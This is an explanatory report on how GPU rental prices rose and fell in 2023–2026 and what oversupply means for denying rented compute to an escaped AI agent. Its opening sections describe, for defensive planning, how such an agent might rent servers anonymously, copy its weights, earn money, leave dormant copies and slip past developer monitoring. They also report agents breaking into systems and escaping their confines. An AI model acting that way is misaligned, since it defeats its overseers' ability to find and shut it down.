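# The fall in GPU rental prices after 2024 and what oversupply means for denying compute to rogue AI agents

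## What is GPU rental, and how could it be used to stop a rogue AI agent?

GPU rental companies charge customers by the hour or for a fixed term to use GPUs, the processors that most AI models run on. Their customers range from students who rent one GPU for an afternoon to AI companies that rent tens of thousands. GPU rental matters for AI safety because an AI system that escaped its developers would still need processors, and renting is one way to get them. If rental companies refused to serve such a system and removed any copies they found on their machines, it would have fewer places to run.

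Those firms would be refusing paying customers, though, and how readily they do that may depend on how many of their machines are idle. This raises the question of whether oversupply, meaning a market in which many rentable GPUs sit idle at current prices, makes it harder to cut a rogue AI agent off from rented computing power ("compute"). The glut of 2024 and 2025 has since given way to a shortage. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported that by March 2026 renters could hardly find spare machines for any length of time. Oversupply was one phase of a cycle, however, and may return.

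### The chips, and why people rent them

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that does thousands of simple calculations at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images for video games, but the design also suits neural networks, because running one consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers. The usual reference for rental prices is the H100, a data-centre chip from Nvidia's Hopper generation. The H200 is a later version with more memory, and the B200 and B300 belong to the newer Blackwell generation. Hosts quote prices per GPU-hour, the use of one GPU for one hour, so running an eight-GPU server for a day uses 192 GPU-hours.

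A server usually has eight GPUs, and a large model may need all of them. A trained model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which the GPUs must hold in their own memory to run the model at a useful speed. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, so it needs two H100s and leaves little memory for the computation. The largest models available for download have around a trillion weights. At one byte each, those weights take up 1,000 gigabytes and need thirteen H100s, more than one server holds. At half a byte each, they fit in a single server with some memory to spare. Running one copy of a strong model therefore takes roughly one or two servers. Training such a model takes thousands of GPUs, but an agent that has copied its own weights elsewhere can run without any further training.

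Few users want to own this equipment. *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* (Patel, Chen and Nishball, 2025), a SemiAnalysis guide to GPU clouds, lists an owner's costs: servers, networking, storage, installation, data centre space, electricity, support engineers and an internet connection. According to the guide, most renters want machines that arrive with the scheduling software already working, so they can work on their models. When a GPU breaks down, renters want to know why but leave the repair to someone else.

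### Who rents GPUs out

Here, a host is any business or person that rents out GPUs. The biggest hosts are the hyperscalers, general cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, for which GPUs are one product among hundreds. A neocloud is a company whose main business is renting out GPUs, such as CoreWeave, Nebius, Crusoe or Lambda. According to Patel and colleagues, large, established companies rent mainly from the hyperscalers and CoreWeave, partly because they trust these hosts with their data, and seldom rent from the newer neoclouds. The hyperscalers charge more for GPU rental.

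GPU marketplaces list machines that belong to many hosts and handle sign-up and payment. SemiAnalysis' *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* distinguishes "platforms", which help an owner of GPUs set up and advertise machines, from "aggregators", which let many owners offer compute to many buyers. Brokers and platforms, which SemiAnalysis compares to estate agents who take a cut of the sale, involve more human contact. An aggregator can do without most of that contact, which is convenient but means that the owner of a server may know almost nothing about the person using it.

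The number of sellers has grown quickly. SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (2025) tracked 209 providers in November 2025, up from 169 that March and 124 in October 2024. A count of companies can easily miss individual owners who list a few machines on a marketplace. It can also miss renters who sublet. During the 2026 shortage, SemiAnalysis heard of renters who divided up their clusters and sublet the parts.

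### The three parts of the rental market

SemiAnalysis divides the GPU rental market by length of commitment. It bases its account on a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers, which it checks against actual transactions. The firm also arranges some of those transactions, so it has both direct knowledge of the market and a commercial interest in it.

Short-term rental covers everything under three months. On-demand customers pay a posted hourly price and can stop at any time. Spot customers rent spare capacity at a changing, usually lower price, but the host can take the machine back. Many hosts rent short-term only the capacity left over from longer commitments, though some, including Runpod and Lambda, have made a good business of short-term rental. Hosts often leave on-demand prices unchanged for long stretches while utilisation, the share of their GPU-hours that paying customers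 use, varies. They cut the price if utilisation falls too low and raise it if the machines are always full.

For contracts of three months to about three years, the host and customer negotiate the price privately, and most sizable hosts prefer a term of at least a year. Smaller AI labs and companies built around AI products do much of their renting through these contracts, for one to three years at a time. One-year contracts also attract customers outside the AI labs and overflow demand from the very large buyers, so SemiAnalysis regards them as the most sensitive sign of a tightening market.

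AI labs also rent whole clusters, which they often help to design, through four- to five-year agreements called offtakes. Such a cluster draws 50 or 100 megawatts or more, enough for roughly 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The neocloud can borrow against the signed contract. Sometimes a hyperscaler signs as the tenant and passes the capacity on to the lab, because lenders trust the hyperscaler's credit.

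A small customer who wants to stay anonymous can realistically rent only in the short-term segment. SemiAnalysis does not make this point, but it follows from how the segments work. Renting one server by the hour through a website involves a posted price and a payment form, while getting a contract involves a sales team, a legal agreement and, when capacity is scarce, a large upfront payment. A shell company with substantial funds and a person to represent it could get further. But a newly escaped agent with a little money would most plausibly start with on-demand machines, from a neocloud or through a marketplace.

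### What counts as a rogue AI agent

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, with little or no human direction. Writers use "rogue" in different ways. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) applies the word to AI that acts outside human control or pursues goals that humans did not intend, which would include an agent misbehaving on its own developer's servers. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) follows the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio in reserving it for AI that has escaped human control and is working towards goals of its own. For the question of rented compute, it is more useful to define a rogue AI agent still more narrowly, as an AI system that runs and gets its own resources outside any person's control. If the developer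 still owns the machines, it can switch them off without a hosting company's help.

No agent is known to have got that far. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) sorts incidents into four types and finds that AI agents have already broken into other people's systems and broken out of the confines set for them. His running example is the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, in spring and summer 2026. In October 2026 he still classed full escape as hypothetical, "but perhaps nearby".

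A full escape would require a combination of abilities that *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls "autonomous replication": earning money, acquiring computing resources, installing and maintaining copies on new systems, and adapting to obstacles. By 2025 models could already start up rented cloud machines and, where security was simple, copy out their own weights. The paper on cryptocurrency points out that coins convert so easily into goods and services that getting them is almost the same as getting resources, which is why some tests of self-replication ask a model to set up a Bitcoin wallet.

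### The compute blockade

A compute blockade is a coordinated effort by hosts to refuse to rent machines to rogue AI agents and to remove any they find running. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, ranks responses to a hostile AI system in three classes of severity. He puts a similar measure, "compute infrastructure denial", in the middle class, above steps that a single data centre can take alone and below shutting off the power supply. He also describes a "self-exfiltration window", a short period in which a capable system has escaped but still depends on compute that people can identify, because it has not yet built up spare copies elsewhere. A blockade would do most good in that period. It covers only rented machines, so it would not stop an agent running on hacked servers or home computers.

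The control could instead be built into the chip. According to Axios, the Center for New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed in 2024 that AI chips work only with a valid "operating license". Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, rate the technical readiness of such controls as low and that of controls at the data centre as high. A blockade by hosts needs no new hardware, but it relies on a few hundred businesses to cooperate.

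Before GPU hosts can cut off a rogue agent, somebody has to notice that it has escaped, confirm it, and tell them what to look for, perhaps the model, the payment accounts or the network addresses it uses. The warning would most likely come from the developer, but the quality of developers' monitoring varies. According to Axios, OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. Anthropic tested its own monitoring ten times against 40 simulated attacks. It missed 20 of them every time and caught only eight in all ten trials. Those attacks were staged acts of sabotage, so the result doesn't measure how often a lab would miss an escaping model, but it suggests that a prompt warning can't be relied on. Governments would also want to know whose agent it was. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, in which participants advised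 the US president on a worldwide cyberattack by rogue agents, proper attribution emerged as a key need for shaping the international response.

Once the warning is out, hosts have to refuse new customers who fit it. This requires vetting, which means checking who a customer is and what the machines are for. Formal vetting is called "know your customer" (KYC), a term from banking. Barnett and colleagues suggest strong KYC, or proof that a human is behind the account, at cloud providers as well as at online financial services and freelance-work sites, where an agent might earn money to rent GPUs. Hosts have to coordinate their refusals because an agent turned away by one can apply to another.

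Refusing new customers does not stop copies that signed up before the warning, so hosts must also search their existing customers. Barnett and colleagues describe this task as finding the physical hardware the system runs on, for instance by tracing its IP address, and mention that watermarks and detectors of AI-written text might help. The search may be short if the agent has reached only a few data centres, but they think tracking it down could be "very difficult or effectively impossible" if it has spread across consumer devices.

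The last step is eviction, in which the host ends the rental, stops the machine and wipes it. Barnett and colleagues consider shutdown relatively straightforward as long as the AI is confined to data centres. Patel and colleagues note that on-demand servers sometimes carry several customers at once, so a host may have to evict the agent without disrupting the others. Eviction also has to last, and Gruetzemacher warns that a hostile system may leave dormant copies on scattered devices and start up again when the restrictions are relaxed. Hosts would then have to keep turning away suspicious customers for as long as a copy might survive, and lose the income from them.

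## How far did H100 rental prices fall, and where are they now?

The price of renting an H100 fell by 44% to 75% between 2023 and 2025, depending on which two prices you compare. One-year contracts reached a low of about $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025 and had risen to $2.35 by March 2026. The most recent price, for 28 November 2026, is $2.95, but it comes from a different kind of index and isn't directly comparable with the contract prices. Newer chips now rent for two to four times as much as an H100, and some of their prices began to fall in late November.

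The range is wide because H100s have no official price. Two companies can pay very different rates for identical capacity without knowing it (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*). Anyone who wants a market price has to estimate it from price lists, surveys or records of completed deals, and these sources give different figures.

### The fall from the 2023 peak

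The claim that H100 rental prices fell from $8 to $2 per GPU-hour comes from *$2 H100s*, an October 2024 article by Eugene Cheah. Cheah co-founded Featherless.AI, which runs openly available AI models for paying customers, and he followed GPU prices because he needed the machines. By his account, H100 rentals started at about $4.70 per GPU-hour after the chip arrived in March 2023 and rose above $8 once AI start-ups were competing for them. For most of 2023, customers could get a price below $4.70 only by paying a very large sum in advance.

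At the start of 2024, several hosts were charging about $2.85 an hour for an H100. By August, customers who bid at auction for a few days or weeks of use could find H100s for $1 to $2, and in October seven resale markets were offering them below $2. Cheah estimated that prices were falling by 40% or more a year, especially for small clusters. Nvidia had projected in its marketing that the price would hold at $4 for four years.

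However, the $8 and $2 prices were for different things. In 2023, customers were paying for machines that were very hard to find. The cheap rentals of August 2024 were small amounts of leftover capacity, often from clusters that someone else had already paid for. Cheah doesn't say what data the $8 figure is based on, so it is probably what the most desperate customers paid rather than an average.

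Prices fell less for long reservations. In 2023, according to Cheah, hosts pressed AI companies to reserve clusters for three to five years at $4 or more, typically with 50% to 100% paid upfront. By October 2024 they were asking $2.85 or more for such reservations, a drop of roughly 30%. He expected big clusters to keep renting for at least $2.90, because the few teams that needed them had no alternative.

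### A longer price series

SemiAnalysis has a more systematic record, which runs from early 2023 to April 2026. The table below gives its H100 prices in dollars per GPU-hour.

| Period | Composite index | On-demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | – | – | 2.70–3.40 |
| Second half of 2023 | 6.62 | – | 2.65–3.30 |
| Q1 2024 | 5.78 | – | 2.50–3.10 |
| Q2 2024 | 4.77 | 3.90 | 2.20–2.50 |
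| Q3 2024 | 4.44 | 3.45 | 2.15–2.45 |
| Q4 2024 | 3.91 | 2.85–3.15 | 1.90–2.10 |
| Q1 2025 | 3.60 | 2.70–3.00 | 1.80–2.10 |
| Q2 2025 | 3.34 | 2.50–3.00 | 1.80–2.10 |
| July 2025 | 2.79 | 2.25–3.00 | 1.70–2.00 |
| August and September 2025 | 2.90 | 2.00–3.00 | 1.50–2.00 |
| October 2025 | 2.84 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.45–1.95 |
| November and December 2025 | 2.80–2.81 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.45–2.00 |
| January 2026 | 2.82 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.50–2.05 |
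| February 2026 | 2.83 | sold out | 1.80–2.35 |
| March 2026 | 2.80 | sold out | 2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | – | sold out | 2.10–2.70 |

The one-year column comes from the firm's monthly survey of buyers and sellers. Each range covers the middle half of the prices they reported, for customers who pay a quarter of the contract in advance. The midpoints are $1.70 for October 2025 and $2.35 for March 2026, the same figures SemiAnalysis gives for its one-year index.

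The composite is harder to interpret. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes it as a weighted average of prices from hyperscalers, neoclouds, marketplaces and aggregators, with hyperscalers weighted most heavily. For the H100, the firm also blends in its contract survey. But the historical figures probably reflect mostly short-term prices, because an earlier edition of SemiAnalysis' table lists the same figures under the heading "Spot Selected Index". The composite also slipped from $2.84 to $2.80 between October 2025 and March 2026 while the one-year contract price rose by 38%, which would be very unlikely if contracts had much influence on it.

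The composite's weight on hyperscalers may also explain its sharpest drop. In June 2025 Amazon Web Services announced price cuts of up to 45% on its Nvidia GPU servers. The composite then fell 16%, from $3.34 in the second quarter to $2.79 in July. Prices in the rest of the market fell much less, with the midpoint of the one-year range going from $1.95 to $1.85.

### How large was the collapse?

The fall to $2 is 75% if measured from $8, or 57% if measured from the $4.70 that Cheah gives as the original rate. The $2 price comes from resale markets, and neither percentage compares the same kind of rental at two dates.

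In the SemiAnalysis columns, the composite price fell by 58%, from $6.62 in the second half of 2023 to $2.79 in July 2025. One-year contracts fell by 44%, from a midpoint of $3.05 in the first half of 2023 to the $1.70 low. On-demand rentals fell by 36%, from $3.90 in the second quarter of 2024 to a midpoint of $2.50 in August 2025, but that column begins after the worst of the shortage and must miss part of the decline. A fall of about half roughly describes a typical renter's experience. The 75% figure better describes a customer who paid the top price in 2023 and could make do with leftover capacity sold at auction a year later.

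The end date also matters. The commonly cited late-2024 price of about $2 an hour for an H100 applied to resale markets and to one-year contracts with a quarter paid in advance. On-demand renters still paid $2.85 to $3.15 in the last quarter of 2024, and the composite price was $3.91.

The two accounts don't fully agree on prices in early 2024. Cheah's $2.85 is well within SemiAnalysis' one-year contract range but only half the composite figure of $5.78. His series may therefore shift from short-term prices in 2023 to something closer to contract prices in 2024, which would make the decline look faster than it was.

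For 2023, SemiAnalysis puts one-year contracts at around $3, whereas Cheah describes reservations at $4 or more. Prepayment can't explain the gap, since Cheah's customers paid more in advance and should have got a lower price. Part of the reason may be that a survey reporting the middle half of prices would leave out the most desperate buyers.

### H100 prices since the market turned

One-year H100 contract prices passed $2 in late January 2026, according to SemiAnalysis, and rose another 15% to 20% by the second half of February. Some customers were renewing contracts at the same rate they had signed two or three years before. By April the midpoint of the survey range was $2.40, so contract prices had regained about half of what they had lost since early 2023.

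The later figures come from other indexes. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reported that the H100 rental price on Ornn, a trading platform for AI compute, was $3.28 on 7 September 2026, up 22% from $2.69 a month earlier. Within those 30 days the price swung between the mid-$2 range and above $3, so comparing different days could have shown a much smaller change.

In mid-October, two measures of the H100's hourly rental price differed by almost 30%. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of completed rentals at neoclouds was $2.74 on 16 October. The median advertised on-demand price that week was $3.53, based on a provisional sample of 36 listings from 34 hosts.

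The transaction index had risen 4.6% in 30 days, which implies it stood at about $2.62 in mid-September. That was nine days after the $3.28 reading on Ornn. Either H100 prices fell by a fifth in little more than a week, or the two indexes measure different things. EconoTimes does not name the index, so we cannot tell which.

The latest H100 figure is $2.95 for 28 November, up 2.1% on the week, from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). EconoTimes calls this an "implied rental price" and again doesn't name the index. Still, all of the autumn readings are consistent with a short-term price of around $3. That is close to the on-demand price at the end of 2024, although the chip is two years older and Nvidia has since announced or sold two later generations of products.

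### Newer chips and the cooling of late November

H100 rental prices have become a poor guide to the rest of the market. The table compares Ornn's prices for 7 September with the implied prices that EconoTimes reported for 28 November, in dollars per GPU-hour.

| Chip | 7 September 2026 | 28 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 3.28 | 2.95 |
| H200 | 4.56 | 6.88 |
| B200 | 6.75 | 9.52 |
| B300 | – | 10.85 |

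These figures may come from different indexes, so the changes are approximate, but the gap between the chips is too large for that to matter much. An H100 cost about half as much to rent as a B200 in September, and less than a third as much by late November. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter on the AI industry, also reports that B200 rents have risen 48% since late August.

Prices then began to slip from this high level. Parekh reports that on 24 November SemiAnalysis told its clients it saw signs of "a broader pricing cooldown" in Nvidia chips. The main example was SpaceX, which rents out GPUs from its data centres around Memphis. It had been charging $15 to $15.50 per GPU-hour for small clusters of Blackwell chips and cut this by 20% to 35%, to between $10 and $12, which was about what large customers such as Anthropic and Google were already paying.

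The new SpaceX price is also close to the $9.52 and $10.85 that EconoTimes gives for the B200 and B300. SpaceX seems to have dropped a premium that small customers paid during the shortage, rather than undercut the market.

An offer of older chips points more clearly towards lower prices. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on a cluster of about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX is offering it to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5. That is 23% below the going rate of $6.53 that Parekh cites. Part of the discount may reflect the cluster's size and the later start date, since the $6.53 is a price for November 2026.

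Ornn's index of completed deals had also fallen. By the end of November, B300 prices were down 24% from mid-October, while H200 prices were down 16% and B200 prices about 9% from early November.

The weekly figures are less uniform. EconoTimes reported that in the week to 28 November, the B300's rental price fell by 5.7%, while the B200's rose by 4.7% and the H200's by 14.7%. In the same month, the H200's price was down by a sixth in another index. The price is too volatile to infer a trend from a few weeks of data.

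Musk disputed that SpaceX's prices were falling overall. In a post on 28 November, summarised in EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026), he agreed that deployments of roughly 5,000 GPUs or fewer were getting cheaper. But he said that tightly connected clusters, which customers need for training large models, were getting more expensive, some of them significantly, and that the company's average price per GPU was rising.

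Musk has an obvious interest in saying so, but his statement is compatible with the reported cut, which applied to small clusters. The average price can also rise without any customer paying more, if a larger share of the chips is in expensive clusters. Cheah saw the same price gap between clusters in 2024, when the host Voltage Park charged more for H100s linked by InfiniBand, a fast network for joining many servers, than for those on ordinary Ethernet.

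In early December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* gave a further hint of spare capacity. It cites brokers who think some AI start-ups committed to more servers than they can use. Similar reselling supplied the cheap H100 rentals of 2024, but no prices have emerged yet this time.

AI companies charge for using their models by the token, a short piece of text. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) found that token prices plunged during 2026 while GPU rental prices rose. A headline about AI getting cheaper may therefore be about token prices rather than GPU rental prices.

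### Why the measures disagree

Much of the disagreement is between posted and transacted prices. An H100 listed at $3.53 counts toward a median of advertised rates even if nobody rents it at that price. The October transaction index covered only actual rentals and gave larger ones more weight. Large customers usually negotiate. In the SpaceX case, for example, small renters had been paying about $15 for chips that Anthropic and Google got for $10 to $12. EconoTimes warns against comparing the two October figures directly, because the samples and dates also differ.

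Rental prices also depend on how much the customer commits to. Spot machines usually rent at a discount, but the discount disappears when machines are scarce. Spot prices react at once to a shortage or a surplus, so they overshoot in both directions. In August 2024 auctioned H100 time cost $1 to $2, while the on-demand price for that quarter was $3.45. In spring 2026 SemiAnalysis found customers competing to pay $14 for spot B200 machines at Amazon, though its composite price for the B200 was $3.68 in April.

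The choice of hosts also affects an index's price, and could leave three accurate indexes a dollar apart. Hyperscalers charge more than neoclouds, and owners on a marketplace often charge less than either. SemiAnalysis weights hyperscalers most heavily, which probably explains why its composite stood well above its own on-demand figures throughout 2024. The October transaction index excluded hyperscalers. The product menu beside Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* labels the firm's H100 index "Neocloud & Hyperscaler", which suggests it covers both.

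Most GPU rental by value happens under contracts whose prices never appear online, so an index built from listings misses most of the market. It may also lag, because hosts often change their posted prices only after contract prices have moved, according to SemiAnalysis. A survey can cover private deals, but it comes out once a month and relies on what buyers and sellers choose to report. SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in presenting its survey as the better measure, though the flat composite of early 2026 supports its case.

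Index builders also smooth their data. According to SemiAnalysis, the composite takes at most one price per host each hour, rejects implausible jumps, and reuses a host's last price for a limited time if a new one is missing. It also phases in each new survey result. These rules stop one faulty listing from moving the index, but they could also make the index slower to show real, rapid price changes.

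Financial firms are now trying to agree on common benchmarks. In August 2026 the exchange operator CME Group announced futures on the H100 and B200, with each contract representing a month's rent for one GPU. Dina reported that the contracts would start trading on 5 October, subject to regulatory review, and would settle in cash against Silicon Data's indexes.

S&P Global, a financial data company, launched its own daily price benchmarks on 1 December. They cover the H100, H200, B200 and B300, and they price on-demand and interruptible (spot) rental separately (吳, 2026, *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品*). This should keep readers from confusing the two kinds of price, a common mistake. The benchmarks can't serve as a reference until cloud companies and traders adopt them.

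Even a perfect price index would be an uncertain guide to oversupply, because oversupply means idle machines. SemiAnalysis considers utilisation a better short-term indicator of on-demand demand than price. Its table shows that customers could still rent an H100 on demand for $2.20 to $3.00 in January 2026 and that none were left in February, but the composite price moved by only one cent.

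## Why did prices fall, and why did they rise again in 2026?

H100 rents fell because the chips companies ordered during the 2023 shortage arrived months late, when many buyers no longer needed them, and because better chips were on the way. Rents rose again in 2026 because coding agents and image and video generators used up the spare machines, while expensive memory delayed new servers and AI labs kept their old ones. A lot of new supply should arrive in 2027, and analysts disagree about whether it will cause another glut.

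### How the 2023 shortage became a surplus

The rush for H100s followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Sellers pitched the new chip as three times as powerful as its predecessor, the A100, for twice the price. According to Cheah, start-up founders hoped that getting H100s early would let them overtake OpenAI, and investors gave them billions of dollars to try. But deliveries ran late, and waiting times peaked at six months or more. Many of the chips ordered in 2023 therefore reached the market at about the same time in 2024. Patel and colleagues also attribute the 2024 price decline to rising H100 production.

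By then many of the buyers had changed their plans. In 2024, small companies that had meant to train their own models from scratch could instead download strong open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V2, and fine-tune them, which means training them a little further on new data. Cheah estimates that training even a small model of 7 billion parameters from scratch takes at least 16 servers, or 128 H100s. Fine-tuning usually takes one server and rarely more than four. Cheah calls some companies' clusters "obsolete on arrival" because the companies switched to fine-tuning after paying for the machines but before they were delivered.

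Those companies had often reserved their clusters for three to five years, so they sublet what they could not use. A typical reseller had 8 to 64 underused servers. It had already paid for them, so it would rather charge a low price and be sure of a tenant than compete with the main hosts at the going rate. Cheah thinks auctions and open listings on resale sites pushed prices down the most.

The largest developers left the rental market because they needed clusters bigger than the roughly 1,000-server ones that hosts offered. Meta and xAI, and arguably OpenAI through Microsoft, built their own. They also preferred to own servers, which count as assets in a company's accounts, whereas rent is purely an expense. The clusters they would have rented became available to everyone else.

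Customers who only wanted to run models had cheaper options than the H100. Nvidia's L40S offered a third of the performance for a fifth of the price. AMD and Intel sold chips that Cheah's company had tested and found suitable for this work. Former cryptocurrency miners were also renting out their GPUs, since Ethereum no longer used them for mining. Most of these machines were too poorly connected to train a large model, but they could run a small one.

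Demand was also weak because most ordinary businesses never rented GPUs. TrendForce's *Why GPU Rental Prices Keep Falling*, which summarises a Financial Times report, explains that a company wanting a chatbot usually buys tokens from OpenAI or Anthropic. The start-ups and research institutes that did rent GPUs mostly had ties to a hyperscaler already. Small hosts were competing for the few customers left, and some cut the price of an A100 to $0.40 an hour while hyperscalers charged more than $4. According to the summary, hyperscalers left their rates largely unchanged, which is hard to reconcile with Amazon's price cuts in June 2025. Still, a tenfold gap for the same chip suggests the small hosts were much more desperate for customers.

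### Were there more clusters than customers?

Cheah supports his account with a rough count. He estimates that in October 2024 fewer than 20 teams worldwide were building models of 70 billion parameters or more, and fewer than 30 were building models of 7 to 70 billion. So fewer than 50 teams might have wanted 16 or more H100 servers for training at any one time. He estimates that there were more than 50 H100 clusters with more than 16 servers.

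This comparison is weaker than it looks. Cheah doesn't list the teams or clusters, and "fewer than 50" against "more than 50" could mean 49 against 51. One big developer can fill several clusters. A host can also divide a cluster among customers who run or fine-tune models, and Cheah says that demand is growing. His count suggests that few customers would pay extra for a large block of connected machines, but it doesn't show how many machines were idle.

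Patel and colleagues describe a SemiAnalysis price model that instead uses past and expected shipments to estimate how many of each AI chip are in use worldwide. The model then calculates the cost of a given amount of computation on each chip and averages these costs, giving more weight to more common chips. Multiplying that average by an H100's speed gives the predicted rental price of an H100. According to SemiAnalysis, its April 2024 forecast for the H100 was within 2% to 3% of the actual price a year later.

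None of the model's three main inputs (chips in use, cost of ownership and speed) measures demand. If the forecast was as accurate as the firm reports, you can explain most of the fall without assuming any GPUs were idle. Each new generation of chips makes computation cheaper, so owners of older chips have to lower their prices to compete.

Patel and colleagues give the example of the GB200 NVL72, a Blackwell system that links 72 GPUs. If it rented for $2.20 per GPU-hour and set the market price of computation, an H100, which is a Hopper GPU, would have to rent for $0.98 to offer the same value. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, went further in March 2025: "When Blackwells start shipping in volume, you couldn't even give Hoppers away".

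Expectations like these can lower rental prices before the new chips arrive. Patel and colleagues thought Huang's remark should lead hosts to seek long contracts to protect themselves from falling prices, while customers might prefer short ones. By late 2024 buyers were already turning their attention to Blackwell, and H100 prices kept falling.

Resale by overcommitted start-ups best explains why small amounts of H100 time cost less than $2 an hour in 2024. Rising production and newer chips better explain the slower, longer fall in one-year contract prices, which continued until October 2025.

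### How much capacity was idle?

The best evidence that machines sat idle is how hosts behaved, since falling prices alone can't show it. SemiAnalysis recalls that hosts had many more GPUs available before late 2025, and that several often bid low for the same customer. They prioritized keeping the machines busy over getting a higher price, partly because they expected the next generation of chips to make their existing ones worth less.

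The timing of the recovery also shows that hosts still had spare machines at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis reports that customers took most of the remaining spare capacity in January and February 2026. Tunguz, a venture capitalist who tracks GPU prices on the Ornn index, found signs of slack in Blackwell chips as well. So many B200s came onto the market in autumn 2025 that by November they cost only $0.28 an hour more than H200s, despite being much better chips.

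Neither SemiAnalysis nor Tunguz gives a figure for the idle share. The spare machines filled up in two months, but that doesn't show there were few of them, because demand was growing so fast that even a large surplus could have disappeared in that time.

The surplus seems to have been thin for some chips in early 2025. After the Chinese company DeepSeek launched its new model, H200 rents briefly stopped falling and even rose, according to Patel and colleagues. The H200's extra memory makes it well suited to running such a large model. Hosts with many idle H200s could have met the new demand without raising prices. Prices then resumed their decline, so the market had spare capacity overall, but a sudden rush for one type of chip could still use up the spare supply of that type.

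### What caused the shortage of 2026?

Demand for H100s held firm in late 2025 and often grew, though most people in the industry had expected rents to keep falling as Blackwell chips arrived. SemiAnalysis attributes this demand first to customers running open-weight models. Such models had reduced demand in 2024 by removing the need for many small training clusters, but running them for millions of daily users also takes a lot of computing.

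Demand then rose sharply with coding agents. An agent calls a model many times during a task, and one programmer may run several agents at once. Annualised revenue at Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, grew from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion about a quarter later. Image and video generators added to the demand because users tend to make many versions of a picture or clip before settling on one. SemiAnalysis names Google's image generator, Nano Banana, and ByteDance's video generator, Seedance, as major examples.

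SemiAnalysis thinks customers could pay much higher prices. If AI tools return five to ten times what they cost, higher GPU rents won't make many users stop using them. The firm bases this partly on its own heavy use of Claude Code, and it admits that the people it knows are unusually involved in AI. The return may well be lower for an ordinary company.

Supply was slow to respond because memory had become so expensive. In the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for two common kinds of memory were heading towards four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen. That lowered the expected return on a new cluster, and some hosts delayed or abandoned their plans. Liu's article for The Information, *Why GPU Server Prices Are Unpredictable*, also links the quick rise in Nvidia server prices to a shortage of memory and other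 parts.

The machines already installed weren't coming back onto the market either. In early 2026 AI labs were renewing their H100 and H200 contracts rather than freeing the clusters for other customers, and some H100 renewals ran for four years. On-demand customers also kept machines between jobs for fear of not getting them back. By April customers had booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September.

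Lenders made the shortage worse for small customers. SemiAnalysis' *how to price a gpu loan* explains that most banks don't yet understand the GPU business well and insist on a creditworthy tenant or guarantor, such as a hyperscaler, before they lend. According to 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), a Chinese news report on SemiAnalysis's data, almost all new capacity in 2026 went into contracts of up to five years with AI labs and hyperscalers. For most of the year, rentals shorter than three years hardly traded.

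Customers couldn't find GPUs in 2026, even though manufacturers were shipping far more AI chips than ever. JPMorgan's June estimate, quoted by Parekh, was 16.3 million chips in 2026, up 61% from 10.1 million in 2025. Total supply is a poor guide to how many machines a small customer can rent if a few large companies take nearly all of it.

Because SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest, its account is worth checking against others. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in May that H100 rents had risen 20% in 2026 and A100 rents 15% (Duprey, 2026, *What Nvidia's CFO Just Revealed About GPU Demand*). Kress also has an interest in strong demand, but customers can easily check whether rents have risen for the A100, a chip from 2020. Around the middle of the year, Amazon raised the price of reserving its best Nvidia machines by 20%. The newsletter ARPU argued that no seller would do that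 in a glut, which seems right, at least for the machines Amazon was selling.

Tunguz found that the B200's price jumped around each major model release after September 2025, and that it rose from $2.31 in early March 2026 to $4.95 in late April. This may be because new models need the extra memory of newer chips. But labs release models so often that almost any jump will fall close to a release, so I put more weight on the general growth in use.

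The prediction that Blackwell would make the H100 obsolete was half right. In late November 2026 an H100 rented for 31% of the price of a B200, a bigger discount than in SemiAnalysis's 2025 example. But the B200 cost $9.52 rather than about $2.20, so the H100 still rented for about three times the $0.98 in the example. The forecasters had underestimated how much people would pay for computation of any kind.

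### The case for a glut in 2027

Rents for the newest chips have begun to fall. SemiAnalysis found that contract prices for the B300 and GB300 dropped 10% in November 2026, the first monthly fall on record for most of those contracts. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply" in recent weeks. Customers who could find nothing in the spring can now book 20,000 GB300s from February 2027 and negotiate the price.

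凤凰网 lists three sources of the new supply. Nvidia is working with partners such as Firmus and GMI to bring more than 600 megawatts online, mostly for contracts of one to three years. SpaceX is building up to 3 gigawatts, which it plans to offer on the short-term market without finding tenants first. Because of new US export rules, new tenants are also needed for about 300 megawatts that overseas customers used to rent.

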